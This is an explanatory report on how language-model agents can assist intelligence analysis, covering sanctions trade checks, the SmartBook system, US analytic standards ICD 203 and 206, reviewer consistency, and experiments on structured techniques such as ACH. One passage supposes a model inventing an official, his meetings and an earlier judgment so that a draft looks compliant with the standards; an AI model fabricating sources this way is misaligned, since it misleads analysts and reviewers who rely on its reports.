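In the year before sanctions, the two records of trade with the neighbour nearly agree. The import figure is 10 per cent higher because importing countries usually count freight and insurance, which exporting countries leave out. Exports of 80 million in the year after sanctions should therefore appear as imports of about 88 million. The neighbour recorded only 20 million, so about 68 million is missing. Over the same period, the producer's direct sales to the sanctioned country fell by 90 million. One explanation is that lorries carried bearings declared for the neighbour straight on to the sanctioned country.

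The model chooses the product codes, translates the customs offices' notes and writes the database query. Software downloads the figures, converts currencies and subtracts one country's figures from the other's. The model may compare codes that do not match, because countries share only the first six digits and define the rest themselves. It may also treat a month the neighbour has not yet published as a month with no imports, which would create a false gap. Software can prevent this second error by storing missing figures separately from zeros.

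Even a correctly calculated gap may have an innocent cause. The neighbour may list imports by the country that made the goods, while the producer lists exports by destination. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The agent can test such explanations by running the same comparison on a similar product not under sanctions. If that product shows the same gap, the cause is probably how the countries record trade. If only bearings show it, the analyst has reason to look for the companies involved, which requires shipping documents, company registers and another round of entity matching.

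### Following a leadership struggle

Software has much less to calculate in a political analysis. Suppose the leader of a ruling party has not appeared in public for three weeks, and an analyst asks whether his deputy is taking over. The agent searches state newspapers, provincial broadcasters, party notices and exile media in the local language. For each reported event, the model records the date, who attended, what titles the report gave them and the order in which it named them. Software then sorts the records by date and counts each senior figure's appearances.

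The timeline might show that the deputy has chaired two meetings the leader normally chairs, and that two of the deputy's former aides have become provincial governors. Both facts fit a takeover, but the meetings would also fit an illness during which the deputy stands in under the party's usual rules. The agent needs to search for facts that would distinguish the two explanations, such as who chaired the meetings when the leader was last on holiday and who approved the governors' appointments. A later section examines whether formal techniques for comparing explanations improve the result.

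Small errors in reading sources can seriously distort the analysis. If the model drops the word "acting" from a translated title, a temporary appointment looks like a promotion. If it records the date of an article as the date of the meeting, the deputy may seem to have moved before the leader disappeared. Twenty websites may carry one news agency's report, and an agent that counts them as twenty sources will greatly overstate the evidence. Software can find near-identical texts, but it is less likely to detect that a journalist has rewritten the same rumour.

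People also change jobs during such a struggle, which makes matching harder. OpenSanctions found that models sometimes failed to recognise a minister of defence who had later become prime minister, because the jobs were so different. An agent that made this mistake would record the deputy as two people after his promotion. The sources are also a problem, since the rival factions may control the newspapers that report on them. If the agent finds no coverage of the leader, he may be ill, an editor may have orders to ignore him, or the agent may have searched for the wrong spelling.

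### SmartBook and later systems

Researchers had joined most of these steps together by 2023. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turned news about the war in Ukraine into reports for intelligence analysts. It grouped articles into major events over two-week periods, and GPT-4 wrote questions about each event. Smaller models picked out sentences that seemed to answer a question and scored how well they answered it. GPT-4 then summarised the five best passages, with citations. The designers fixed the order of the steps in advance, so SmartBook had less freedom than a present-day agent.

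Ten analysts with government or military experience tried SmartBook. All of them thought it would help in writing situation reports, and eight considered its information accurate and reliable. In a separate test, evaluators rated the usefulness of 50 SmartBook summaries at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for summaries from a model that searched the web. One of the web-based summaries falsely stated that Ukraine, as well as Russia, was using Iranian-made drones. An analyst with ten years' experience also edited 94 SmartBook summaries to a professional standard. The analyst removed less than 2.5 per cent of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence.

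About 97 per cent of the sentences had a citation, but an automated check found that the cited text fully supported only 69 per cent. The check used a language model, which may have misjudged some sentences. Still, a reader who took a citation as proof would often have been misled. Newer models would probably do better, so these figures are best used as a baseline.

Later research has produced many more systems but few measurements of this kind. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. It reported a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. Most of the studies dealt with collecting and analysing material,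 and far fewer with verifying it or writing the report. None of the studies that tested agents included an adversary trying to deceive them.

Results also depended on the type of test. Palmieri and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. Another test was based on the work of real analysts, who sort incoming reports, search for more information and write up their findings. No model in this test produced acceptable work when describing complex attackers or writing the final report. Both tests concern cyber threats rather than foreign politics, but they suggest that a high score on separate questions is poor evidence that an agent can complete a whole assessment.

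### How errors compound

Finishing an assessment is harder than answering a question partly because an assessment takes many steps. If every step must succeed, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the chances for each step. Twenty steps that are each 99 per cent reliable all succeed 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95 per cent each, they all succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

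The models in Huyut's study compared birth dates correctly in about 98.4 per cent of alerts. At that rate, about 28 per cent of 20-alert batches would contain at least one date error. A few lines of ordinary code can compare dates without error, so handing that step to software would avoid these mistakes.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that mistakes occur independently and that nobody corrects them. Checking and retrying raise the success rate considerably. Suppose each step is 95 per cent reliable, a check catches four out of five failures, and the agent retries those steps once with the same 95 per cent chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and the chance that all twenty succeed rises from 36 to 79 per cent. Alternative routes also help. If two registers list B's owners, an agent that fails to read one can still get the answer from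 the other.

Retries work best when a failure is obvious and its cause is temporary, such as a register that did not respond or a mistyped query. They help little when the model's reasoning is wrong, because it is likely to repeat the mistake. An agent that multiplies shareholdings will get 25 per cent for B on every attempt, and a second copy of the same model may approve the result. A test case with a known answer would expose the error.

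Mistakes in real work are rarely independent. If the agent picks the wrong Khalid Mehmood at the matching step, it may go on to find that man's companies, add up his shares and cite the correct registers without another error, so checks on those later steps would all pass. An analyst with limited time therefore gains more from confirming the identity than from rechecking the sums.

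## Can a model's draft meet the standards set for intelligence analysis?

An agent can complete every step correctly and still produce a draft that reviewers reject. American reviewers judge drafts against ICD 203, which covers all analytic products of the US intelligence agencies, with no exception for model-written text.

Congress ordered such standards after two failures. US agencies did not foresee the September 11 attacks, and in October 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law led to the creation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and called for checks on whether assessments described their sources, expressed doubt properly, separated evidence from assumptions and considered alternatives. ODNI first issued ICD 203 in 2007 and replaced it with a new version in 2015. Marcoci, Vercammen and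 Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war later asked for much the same. The inquiry also warned analysts against turning a supposition into a certainty by repeating it.

### Five standards and nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available intelligence, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. These nine mostly concern the written analysis itself. The table applies them to the earlier question of whether a foreign coalition government will survive a budget vote in March.

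| Tradecraft standard | What the draft must do | In the coalition assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Say that the party official attends leadership meetings but wants his party to look loyal |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely the outcome is and explain the doubt | Say that survival is likely, and which votes are in doubt |
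| 3. Evidence and judgment | Separate reported information, assumptions and conclusions | Separate what the official said from what the analyst infers |
| 4. Alternatives | Weigh other plausible explanations or outcomes | Consider a minority government that survives on abstentions |
| 5. Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications | Say what a collapse would mean for a pending trade agreement |
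| 6. Argument | Put the main message first and support it without contradiction | Open with the coalition's chances |
| 7. Change | Say whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why | Compare it with January's assessment |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment possible, precise enough to check later | Name the vote and its date |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts or maps where they make the message clearer | Show the seats each party holds |

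Reviewers are supposed to apply the standards in proportion, so a two-paragraph note written in a crisis need not discuss alternatives as fully as a long estimate.

### Words for probability

ICD 203 gives each probability term a range, so "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. It offers two sets of terms, and an assessment that mixes them must state that the equivalent terms mean the same thing. British analysts use a separate scale, PHIA's probability yardstick.

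| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
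| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates a 22 per cent chance has to round it up or down to fit a term. A 42 per cent chance of collapse is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister might prepare for a realistic possibility but not for an unlikely event. A model trained on both countries' documents may mix the scales unless its instructions name one. Once the model has given a number, ordinary software can choose the right term.

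ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst with one untested informant may think a coup very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. The directive forbids stating both in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Models often break this rule with phrases such as "we assess with high confidence that the coalition will likely survive", which are common in the news reports and official statements they were trained on.

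### What a model can satisfy in form

Current models can easily meet the standards for argument and visuals, at least on the surface. They write clear prose, put the conclusion first when told to, and can write code that turns a table of seats into a chart. They also do well on timeliness. But an opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that high-quality visuals may convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. In the coalition case, a chart that colours every member of parliament as for or against the budget would hide the few whose votes nobody knows.

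A model can also list alternative outcomes in seconds. Under ICD 203, the draft should also assess each plausible alternative and, where appropriate, identify indicators, which are events that would make it more or less likely. A weak draft may offer an alternative that no evidence supports, or one that restates the main judgment. The reviewer can ask what the analyst would expect to see in February under each alternative. If the answers are all the same, the alternatives do not help the reader.

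Whether a draft is relevant depends mainly on what the analyst tells the model. If the analyst explains that the minister must decide before the vote whether to sign a trade agreement, the draft can address that decision. Otherwise it will probably contain general remarks about regional stability. The standard on uncertainty also requires specifics. A model can easily add that "information is limited", but the reader needs to know which missing fact matters, such as whether the finance minister has promised to keep fuel subsidies.

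### What requires a record of the sources

The third tradecraft standard requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) examined what a model would need to do to meet this standard and the one on alternatives. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, chose these two because they can be tested simply. He wrote criteria for an experiment but reported no results, so the paper gives no evidence of how well models perform.

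McMahon's main example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy. The team saw the suspect drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A summary that says he "drove evasively" replaces these three observations with a judgment. McMahon wants the model to report the observations first, quote the original where exact words matter, and cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests an attempt to escape surveillance. If a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, the model must revise its findings. It must also explain why the evidence or assumptions behind each alternative it offers are weaker than those behind its main judgment.

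An agent that stores every item with its source, as the previous section described, can meet much of this specification. It can label each sentence as information, assumption or judgment and link the information to a document. Somebody still has to check those links, as SmartBook's weak citations showed.

Assumptions are harder to record than facts. If a model's draft assumes that subsidies will continue, no search result contains that assumption, and the log of the model's steps may not show it either. The analyst has to find it by asking what would make the conclusion wrong.

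Checking a draft against the broader standard that analysis should use all available intelligence also requires a record of what the agent searched and what it could not open. A draft based on everything in one database may look complete even though the decisive report is in a file that the analyst has no permission to see.

### What a model may lack

The first tradecraft standard covers an informant's access, motives and possible deception. A model can repeat what the collectors wrote about the informant, but it cannot telephone the officer who met him. It can learn that the informant lost his post last week only if that is recorded in a document it can access. If the source is a newspaper, the model may rely on outdated training data and call the paper independent, even though a minister's brother bought it last year.

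A model may also give the wrong reason for a change in judgment. Suppose that in January a model gave the coalition an even chance of surviving, and now it calls survival likely. If the analyst supplies both drafts, the model can write a plausible reason for the change, such as a new embassy report. But the real reason may be that the agency replaced the model, or that the same model gave a different answer on a second attempt. The analyst can test this by giving the current model only January's evidence. If it still calls survival likely, the new report did not cause the change.

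The objectivity standard requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. A model's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable, so including a paragraph headed "assumptions" does not prove that its draft meets this standard.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force unit, asks how to verify that a model meets the standards on objectivity, political independence and sourcing. The unit thinks models' ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a subject is too useful to ignore. But it notes that nobody would trust a human analyst who invented sources or answered the same question differently each time.

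### Correcting a faulty sentence

Suppose an agent has found press articles and one embassy report on the coalition, and writes this:

> Reliable sources confirm with high confidence that the weakened coalition will likely survive the March vote, in line with previous assessments.

A version that follows the standards would be longer:

> The coalition is likely to survive the budget vote on 14 March. An official from the junior coalition party told the embassy on 20 February that his party would stay if the budget kept fuel subsidies. He attends the party's leadership meetings but has an interest in making the party look loyal. We assume that the finance minister will keep the subsidies. If she cuts them, the coalition is unlikely to survive. We have moderate confidence in our judgment because it depends mainly on one person's account. We have raised our estimate from a roughly even chance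 in January because of the official's account.

| Faulty wording | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliable sources" | Describes one official, his access and his motive | The plural implied that several sources agreed |
| "confirm" | "told the embassy" | Nobody can confirm the result of a future vote, and the reader needs to see what was reported and what was inferred |
| "with high confidence ... likely" | Puts confidence and likelihood in separate sentences | ICD 203 forbids combining them |
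| "high" | "moderate", with a reason | One person's account is a narrow basis |
| "weakened" | Removed | The sentence gave no evidence for this description |
| "the March vote" | Gives the date | Readers can later check the judgment against the result |
| No stated assumption | Adds the subsidies, and what follows if the minister cuts them | The conclusion depends on them |
| "in line with previous assessments" | Gives January's judgment and the reason for the change | The claim was false |

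The corrected version also takes "likely", "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" from the same set of terms. A full assessment would add endnotes and discuss other outcomes.

A model can write the corrected paragraph even without the right records, by inventing the official, his meetings and the January judgment, and the result would look just as compliant. The reviewer has to open the embassy report and the January assessment to tell whether the details are real.

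### Whether analysts can cite a model

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as ICD 206, sets the rules for those endnotes. Analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever the text cites a source or a judgment depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original source in usable form, so if an agent finds the official's remark in a colleague's summary, the endnote should cite the embassy report. ICD 206 also discourages exhaustive lists, so adding more links than needed does not bring a draft closer to compliance. It strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most, where they agree or conflict, and how strong they are together.

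ICD 206 requires agencies to keep, for at least a year, a record of sources that disappear or change, and it gives the transcript of a chat session as an example. The directive predates ChatGPT, but the same reasoning applies to a conversation with a model. In a crisis, an agency may send out an assessment without full sourcing if it reissues the assessment with its sources within 30 days. Agencies remove the sourcing before they publish an assessment, so outsiders cannot check a model's citations.

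In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a non-public 2017 version and applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports. The earlier version did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research, the new one treats AI tools as sources and requires enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* gives a sample description of such a source, which names the platform and reproduces the prompt, a request for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

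Analysts can therefore cite a model, but the citation is useful only for what the model did. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 social media posts by whether they support the coalition, and the assessment reports that 40 per cent do. The model produced that figure, so the reader needs to know the model's version, its instructions and how often it misclassifies a post. If the model's output includes the official's promise to stay in the coalition, the model has only repeated what the embassy wrote. Citing the model for the promise would hide the original source and make the claim harder to check. In the Beijing example, an analyst who wanted to use a date from the report would still need to find the article it came from.

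A reader cannot reproduce an answer from the prompt alone, because a model can respond differently to the same words. The platform's name may not identify the model, since StateChat kept its name when the State Department changed suppliers. The analyst therefore needs to save the answer itself, with the date and model version. McMahon also noted that analysts may not know when AI has shaped the material they receive. An analyst may have no indication that software translated an intercepted call or ranked the reports in a search.

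### How consistently people apply the standards

ODNI's reviewers mark assessments using the Rating Scale, an unpublished 26-page guide described by van Gelder, a member of the Australian research group that tested it. Two reviewers agree on a mark for each tradecraft standard, from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent, and a third checks their work. The accuracy standard has its own labels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how firmly a draft states its judgments, since reviewers cannot yet know whether a forecast will come true. In the researchers' simplified version, an unconditional judgment earned full marks, so a model that made a firm but false forecast would have outscored one that made a correct conditional forecast.

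Adding up the marks can also hide a serious weakness. The eight standards with numbered marks give a maximum of 24, so a draft with terrible logic and top marks elsewhere would score 21. One alternative van Gelder discusses is to set minimum marks, so that, for example, a draft can be rated excellent only if its reasoning is excellent.

Marcoci and colleagues ran two experiments on how consistently people use the scale. In the first, 41 postgraduate students marked 27 reports, with about three students marking each. The reports were answers to invented reasoning problems that contained all the necessary information. The researchers left out the standard on explaining change because there were no earlier reports to compare against. Agreement was 0.29, where 1 means perfect consistency. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups discussing and marking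 a practice report. Agreement then reached 0.61 for reports with three raters. The correlation between students' marks and those of experienced evaluators also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

The improvement is less certain than it looks, partly because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second agreement figure ran from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen the 13 reports that caused the most disagreement in the first experiment, and agreement on such reports would tend to rise on a second attempt even without training. Students who practised together also marked the same report afterwards, so a lenient group would have agreed on a high mark and a strict group on a low one. This raises the measured consistency without bringing the groups closer to a common standard. The closer match with experienced evaluators is better evidence that practice helped.

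Even after practice, two students marking the same report differed by an average of 4.1 points out of 24. They became more consistent on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but still disagreed substantially about sources, logic and accuracy, which are also among the hardest things to check in a model's draft. A follow-up paper, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), concluded that reliable marking requires several people. ODNI's reviewers have more training than the students and discuss their marks, so they may do better.

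Van Gelder reports that raters in the follow-up study also said the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired reviewer may check that a report contains a passage on assumptions but not whether it identifies the right ones. Models are especially good at producing such passages, so a careless reviewer may overrate their drafts.

These results also limit what an agency can learn by comparing a model's marks on drafts with those of human reviewers. That comparison is the obvious way to test the CIA's planned "coworkers," which are meant to check drafts against tradecraft standards. If the combined marks of three people have a reliability of 0.61, even a perfect grader would correlate with them at only about 0.78, the square root of 0.61. A lower correlation could reflect the model's mistakes or the reviewers' inconsistency. A cleaner test would be to plant known faults in drafts, such as a missing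 assumption or a source that does not support its sentence, and count how many the model finds.

### Rewriting the standards or keeping them

US intelligence agencies acknowledged in 2024 that they needed new tradecraft and training for generative AI (The Washington Times, 2024). People disagree about how much of ICD 203 should change. The directive does not mention AI, but its first tradecraft standard covers "methodologies", which could include the use of a model.

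McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to the standard on objectivity. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He limited the requirement to assessments and judgments because AI already processes so much of the underlying data that disclosing every use would be impractical. The proposal depends on analysts understanding what a model has contributed. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for all-source analysts, argues that most analysts receive little training in this.

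The writer in The Cipher Brief would keep the principles and update the details. Assessments would record the data and prompts a model used and why the analyst chose that model, and the tools would enforce these rules. The writer also warns that tradecraft can become a bureaucratic performance, a danger that more documentation could increase. Schlickenmaier goes further and argues that generative AI requires radical change in how intelligence agencies work, supported by new investment and policies.

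The case for leaving ICD 203 unchanged is that its requirements apply no matter who wrote the draft. A reader needs to know an informant's motives whether a person or a model summarised his report. Rules about particular tools also go out of date, and a separate directive can cover the technology. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, already requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. On this view, details such as prompts and model versions belong in the sourcing rules, which ODNI can revise without changing its definition of good analysis. This seems the better approach for most of the proposed changes. The exception is the standard on explaining change, which could usefully require an analyst to say when a judgment changed because of a different model rather than new evidence.

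Some critics doubt the standards themselves. Marcoci and colleagues describe a long dispute in which some scholars call the standards common sense and others blame the failures of 2001 and 2002 mainly on policymakers. Before the Iraq war, an American official questioned the credibility of Curveball, the informant behind the claims about mobile weapons laboratories. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. Better tradecraft might not have changed that decision, even though it would have recorded the official's doubt.

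*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that tradecraft norms grew out of the views of respected insiders and have only a loose basis in the science of judgment. It suggests that some practices may make analysis worse. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether assessments that score well are more often right. ODNI's reviewers enter their marks in a database, so the office could check whether highly marked assessments were more accurate in cases where the outcome is known. If they were not, training models to earn high marks would make drafts look better without making them more reliable.

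## Do structured analytic techniques help people or models?

ICD 203 directs analysts to use reasoning techniques that expose and reduce bias. In practice this usually means structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures that make analysts set out their reasoning so others can check it. American and British agencies have taught these procedures for years, with little evidence that they make assessments more accurate. A language model can run any of them in minutes, so agencies may soon use them far more often.

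### The techniques and the errors they target

In the earlier case, a party leader has not appeared in public for three weeks. He may be ill while his deputy stands in, or the deputy may be taking over. An analyst could apply five common techniques to the case.

| Technique | What the analyst does | Error it targets | In the leadership case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Lists what the judgment takes for granted and asks what supports it | Treating an untested belief as fact | Asks whether state media would report an illness at all |
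| ACH | Scores each item of evidence against every explanation | Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief | Scores each meeting and appointment against both illness and takeover |
| Devil's advocacy | Argues against the prevailing view | Groupthink, when a group's wish for consensus discourages dissent | Argues that the leader is well and still in charge |
| Red teaming | Reasons from the position of a foreign leader or adversary | Mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders behave like one's own | Asks what the deputy would do first, given his rivals and the party's rules |
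| Indicators of change | Lists in advance the events that would signal a shift, then checks for them regularly | Anchoring, or moving too little from a first impression | Watches for a change in the leader's bodyguard |

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2017 review by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, lists confirmation bias, groupthink, mirror imaging and anchoring among the biases most often seen in intelligence work. A primer by the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, has analysts generate possible explanations before they test any. The order matters because analysts cannot choose an explanation that nobody has listed, whichever technique they use.

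### An ACH table and Bayes' rule

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out ACH in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts tend to collect support for the explanation they already prefer, and much of it would fit other explanations equally well. Heuer therefore told them to look for evidence against each hypothesis and to favour the one with the least against it. The analyst puts hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, rates each pair as consistent or inconsistent, removes rows that do not help distinguish the hypotheses, and then adds up only the inconsistencies.

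In this invented example, the last column gives each item's probability if the leader is ill, divided by its probability if the deputy is taking over.

| Evidence | Hypothesis 1: the leader is ill | Hypothesis 2: the deputy is taking over | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy chaired two of the leader's meetings | Weakly inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
| Two of the deputy's former aides became governors | Weakly inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
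| The leader's brother took command of the capital's garrison | Consistent | Strongly inconsistent | 10 |
| Result | 2 items against | 1 item against | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 |

Counting inconsistencies favours a takeover, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, favours illness. It multiplies the odds before the evidence arrived by the ratio for each item. If the two explanations began as equally likely and the items are independent, the odds are now 6.4 to 1 that the leader is ill, a probability of about 86 per cent. The garrison appointment fits a takeover so poorly that it would take eleven items as weak as the other two to outweigh it, although two are enough in a simple count.

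A common version of ACH scores weak inconsistencies as −1 and strong ones as −2, which produces a tie here. An analyst who thought the first two items too weak to mark would favour illness. Three analysts who agree on every fact can therefore reach three different conclusions, depending on where they draw the lines between neutral, weak and strong.

ACH also doesn't account for what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose that in this country a leader's long absence has meant a takeover four times as often as an illness. The odds in favour of illness then fall from 6.4:1 to 1.6:1, a probability of about 62 per cent.

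Bayes' rule also gives wrong results if the rows are not independent. Suppose 20 websites carry one news agency's report about the deputy's meetings, and an agent enters each page as a separate item with a ratio of 0.8. The odds shift from 6.4 to 1 for illness to nearly 11 to 1 for a takeover, even though the copies add no new evidence. Once the analyst has the original report, a copy, even a reworded one, is equally likely to appear under either explanation, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds. A report from a second journalist who attended one of the meetings would add evidence. ACH makes double counting easy because the analyst rates one row at a time and never has to check whether two rows share a source.

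### Experiments on analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) is the most direct test of ACH on working analysts. Its participants were 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The others solved the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

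Analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46 per cent chance of being a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda. Of the analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), 36 per cent correctly chose Conda, compared with 33 per cent of the others. Guessing at random would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The groups were so small that the result is compatible with ACH raising or lowering the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

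The analysts' written work is more informative. Only five of the 25 who used ACH followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better method because it uses all the information. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. Only three took account of the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group. This omission mattered because the 12 characteristics fitted the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, as can be seen by dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population. The Conda were the better answer because there were six times as many of them.

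ACH did improve some of the analysts' habits. Those who used it were more likely to consider all 12 characteristics, ask which ones distinguished the tribes, and check whether changing an assumption would alter their answer.

The same analysts also filled in a questionnaire asking for the probability of each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. On average, each probability was off by 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

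Adjusting and averaging the analysts' estimates afterwards helped much more than the technique. Adjusting each analyst's four figures to add up to 100 per cent cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging just three analysts' figures achieved most of that reduction. Averaging random numbers also reduces their error, which explains part of this improvement. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for random numbers.

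Defenders of ACH could argue that it helps most with real problems, which are messier than this one because evidence may be false and nobody supplies the percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. Older experiments gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments on military analysts, published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment with 24 people, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among those with no intelligence background, partly because the experienced participants showed less bias to begin with.

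Chang and colleagues, in a 2018 critique that Dhami and colleagues cite, object that training concentrates on bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and neglects inconsistency, which scatters them. A procedure with many loosely defined steps can increase the scatter. ACH does not define "consistent", so one analyst may rate how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, while another rates how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. A British defence intelligence manual also calls its method ACH, but it tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under a hypothesis and add up the scores, which is nearly the reverse of Heuer's rule. Critics also warn that telling analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them too cautious.

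### What defenders say

Defenders reply that accuracy is only part of the purpose. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques mainly make reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. They also leave a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop, as happens in the Cabinet Office's formal reviews of British assessments. The tribe experiment gives this argument some support, because nine analysts departed from their own tables, and a reviewer could not have seen this from their conclusions alone.

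Gustafson also argues that the discipline reduces the risk of a catastrophic misjudgment. This claim is harder to test because such misjudgments are rare and nobody knows what the same analysts would have concluded without the technique.

Artner and colleagues looked for benefits in finished intelligence. They read 29 CIA assessments posted during two weeks in July 2014 and found that six openly used structured techniques. Three built alternative scenarios, one checked assumptions, one had two teams argue rival positions and one listed indicators. None openly used ACH. In two further samples of American intelligence papers, four of 14 and eight of 20 used at least one technique. Papers that used techniques generally covered more possible outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. But the reviewers knew which papers had used a technique and did not check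 whether the papers' judgments came true. They also thought many of the papers without techniques were excellent. Better analysts, or those with more time, may have been more likely to use the techniques.

Some researchers would combine structured techniques with forecasting methods, which have a better record on accuracy. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that closer links between the two would improve analysts' judgments about the future.

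The analysts Artner and colleagues interviewed complained most about time. Many considered the techniques too slow for short deadlines, though supporters thought that using them early saved editing later. A model largely removes this delay because it can quickly fill in a table of five hypotheses and 60 items, but its speed doesn't show whether the table is any good.

### Models generating hypotheses

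Models are good at proposing explanations, but making them follow a procedure does not reliably improve the result. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases drawn from research papers, company accounts, computer failures and accident investigations. Software had removed the conclusions, and the models had to propose explanations worth investigating. Each model did this once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It could choose several techniques and feed the results of one into the next. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, and the study converted its judgments into ratings like those used in chess.

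Kimi K2.5, which had ranked last without the techniques, gained the most from them, at 88 rating points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had ranked near the top, lost the most, at nearly 60 points. The best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Across all 15 models, however, a model's original rating barely predicted whether the techniques would help it. One reason the techniques sometimes failed was that their steps reduced the number of candidate explanations.

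Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons produced a very similar ranking of the models. However, they judged how well argued and useful the explanations were, and a useful explanation can still be false. None of the cases came from intelligence work. Each model also chose its own techniques, so the results do not isolate the effect of ACH.

A smaller test suggests that following a set procedure may have both benefits and drawbacks. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave GPT-4, now an old model, ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. They asked it either for hypotheses straight away or for a fixed series of intermediate steps, and compared its answers with earlier work by people recruited online. An answer key listed the relevant facts and 15 hypotheses.

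| Who did the analysis | Facts found (in full detail) | Hypotheses found, out of 15 (in full detail) |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 17 (17) | 4 (4) |
| GPT-4, asked for hypotheses | 6 (0) | 10 (6) |
| GPT-4, working step by step | 9 (5) | 3 (3) |

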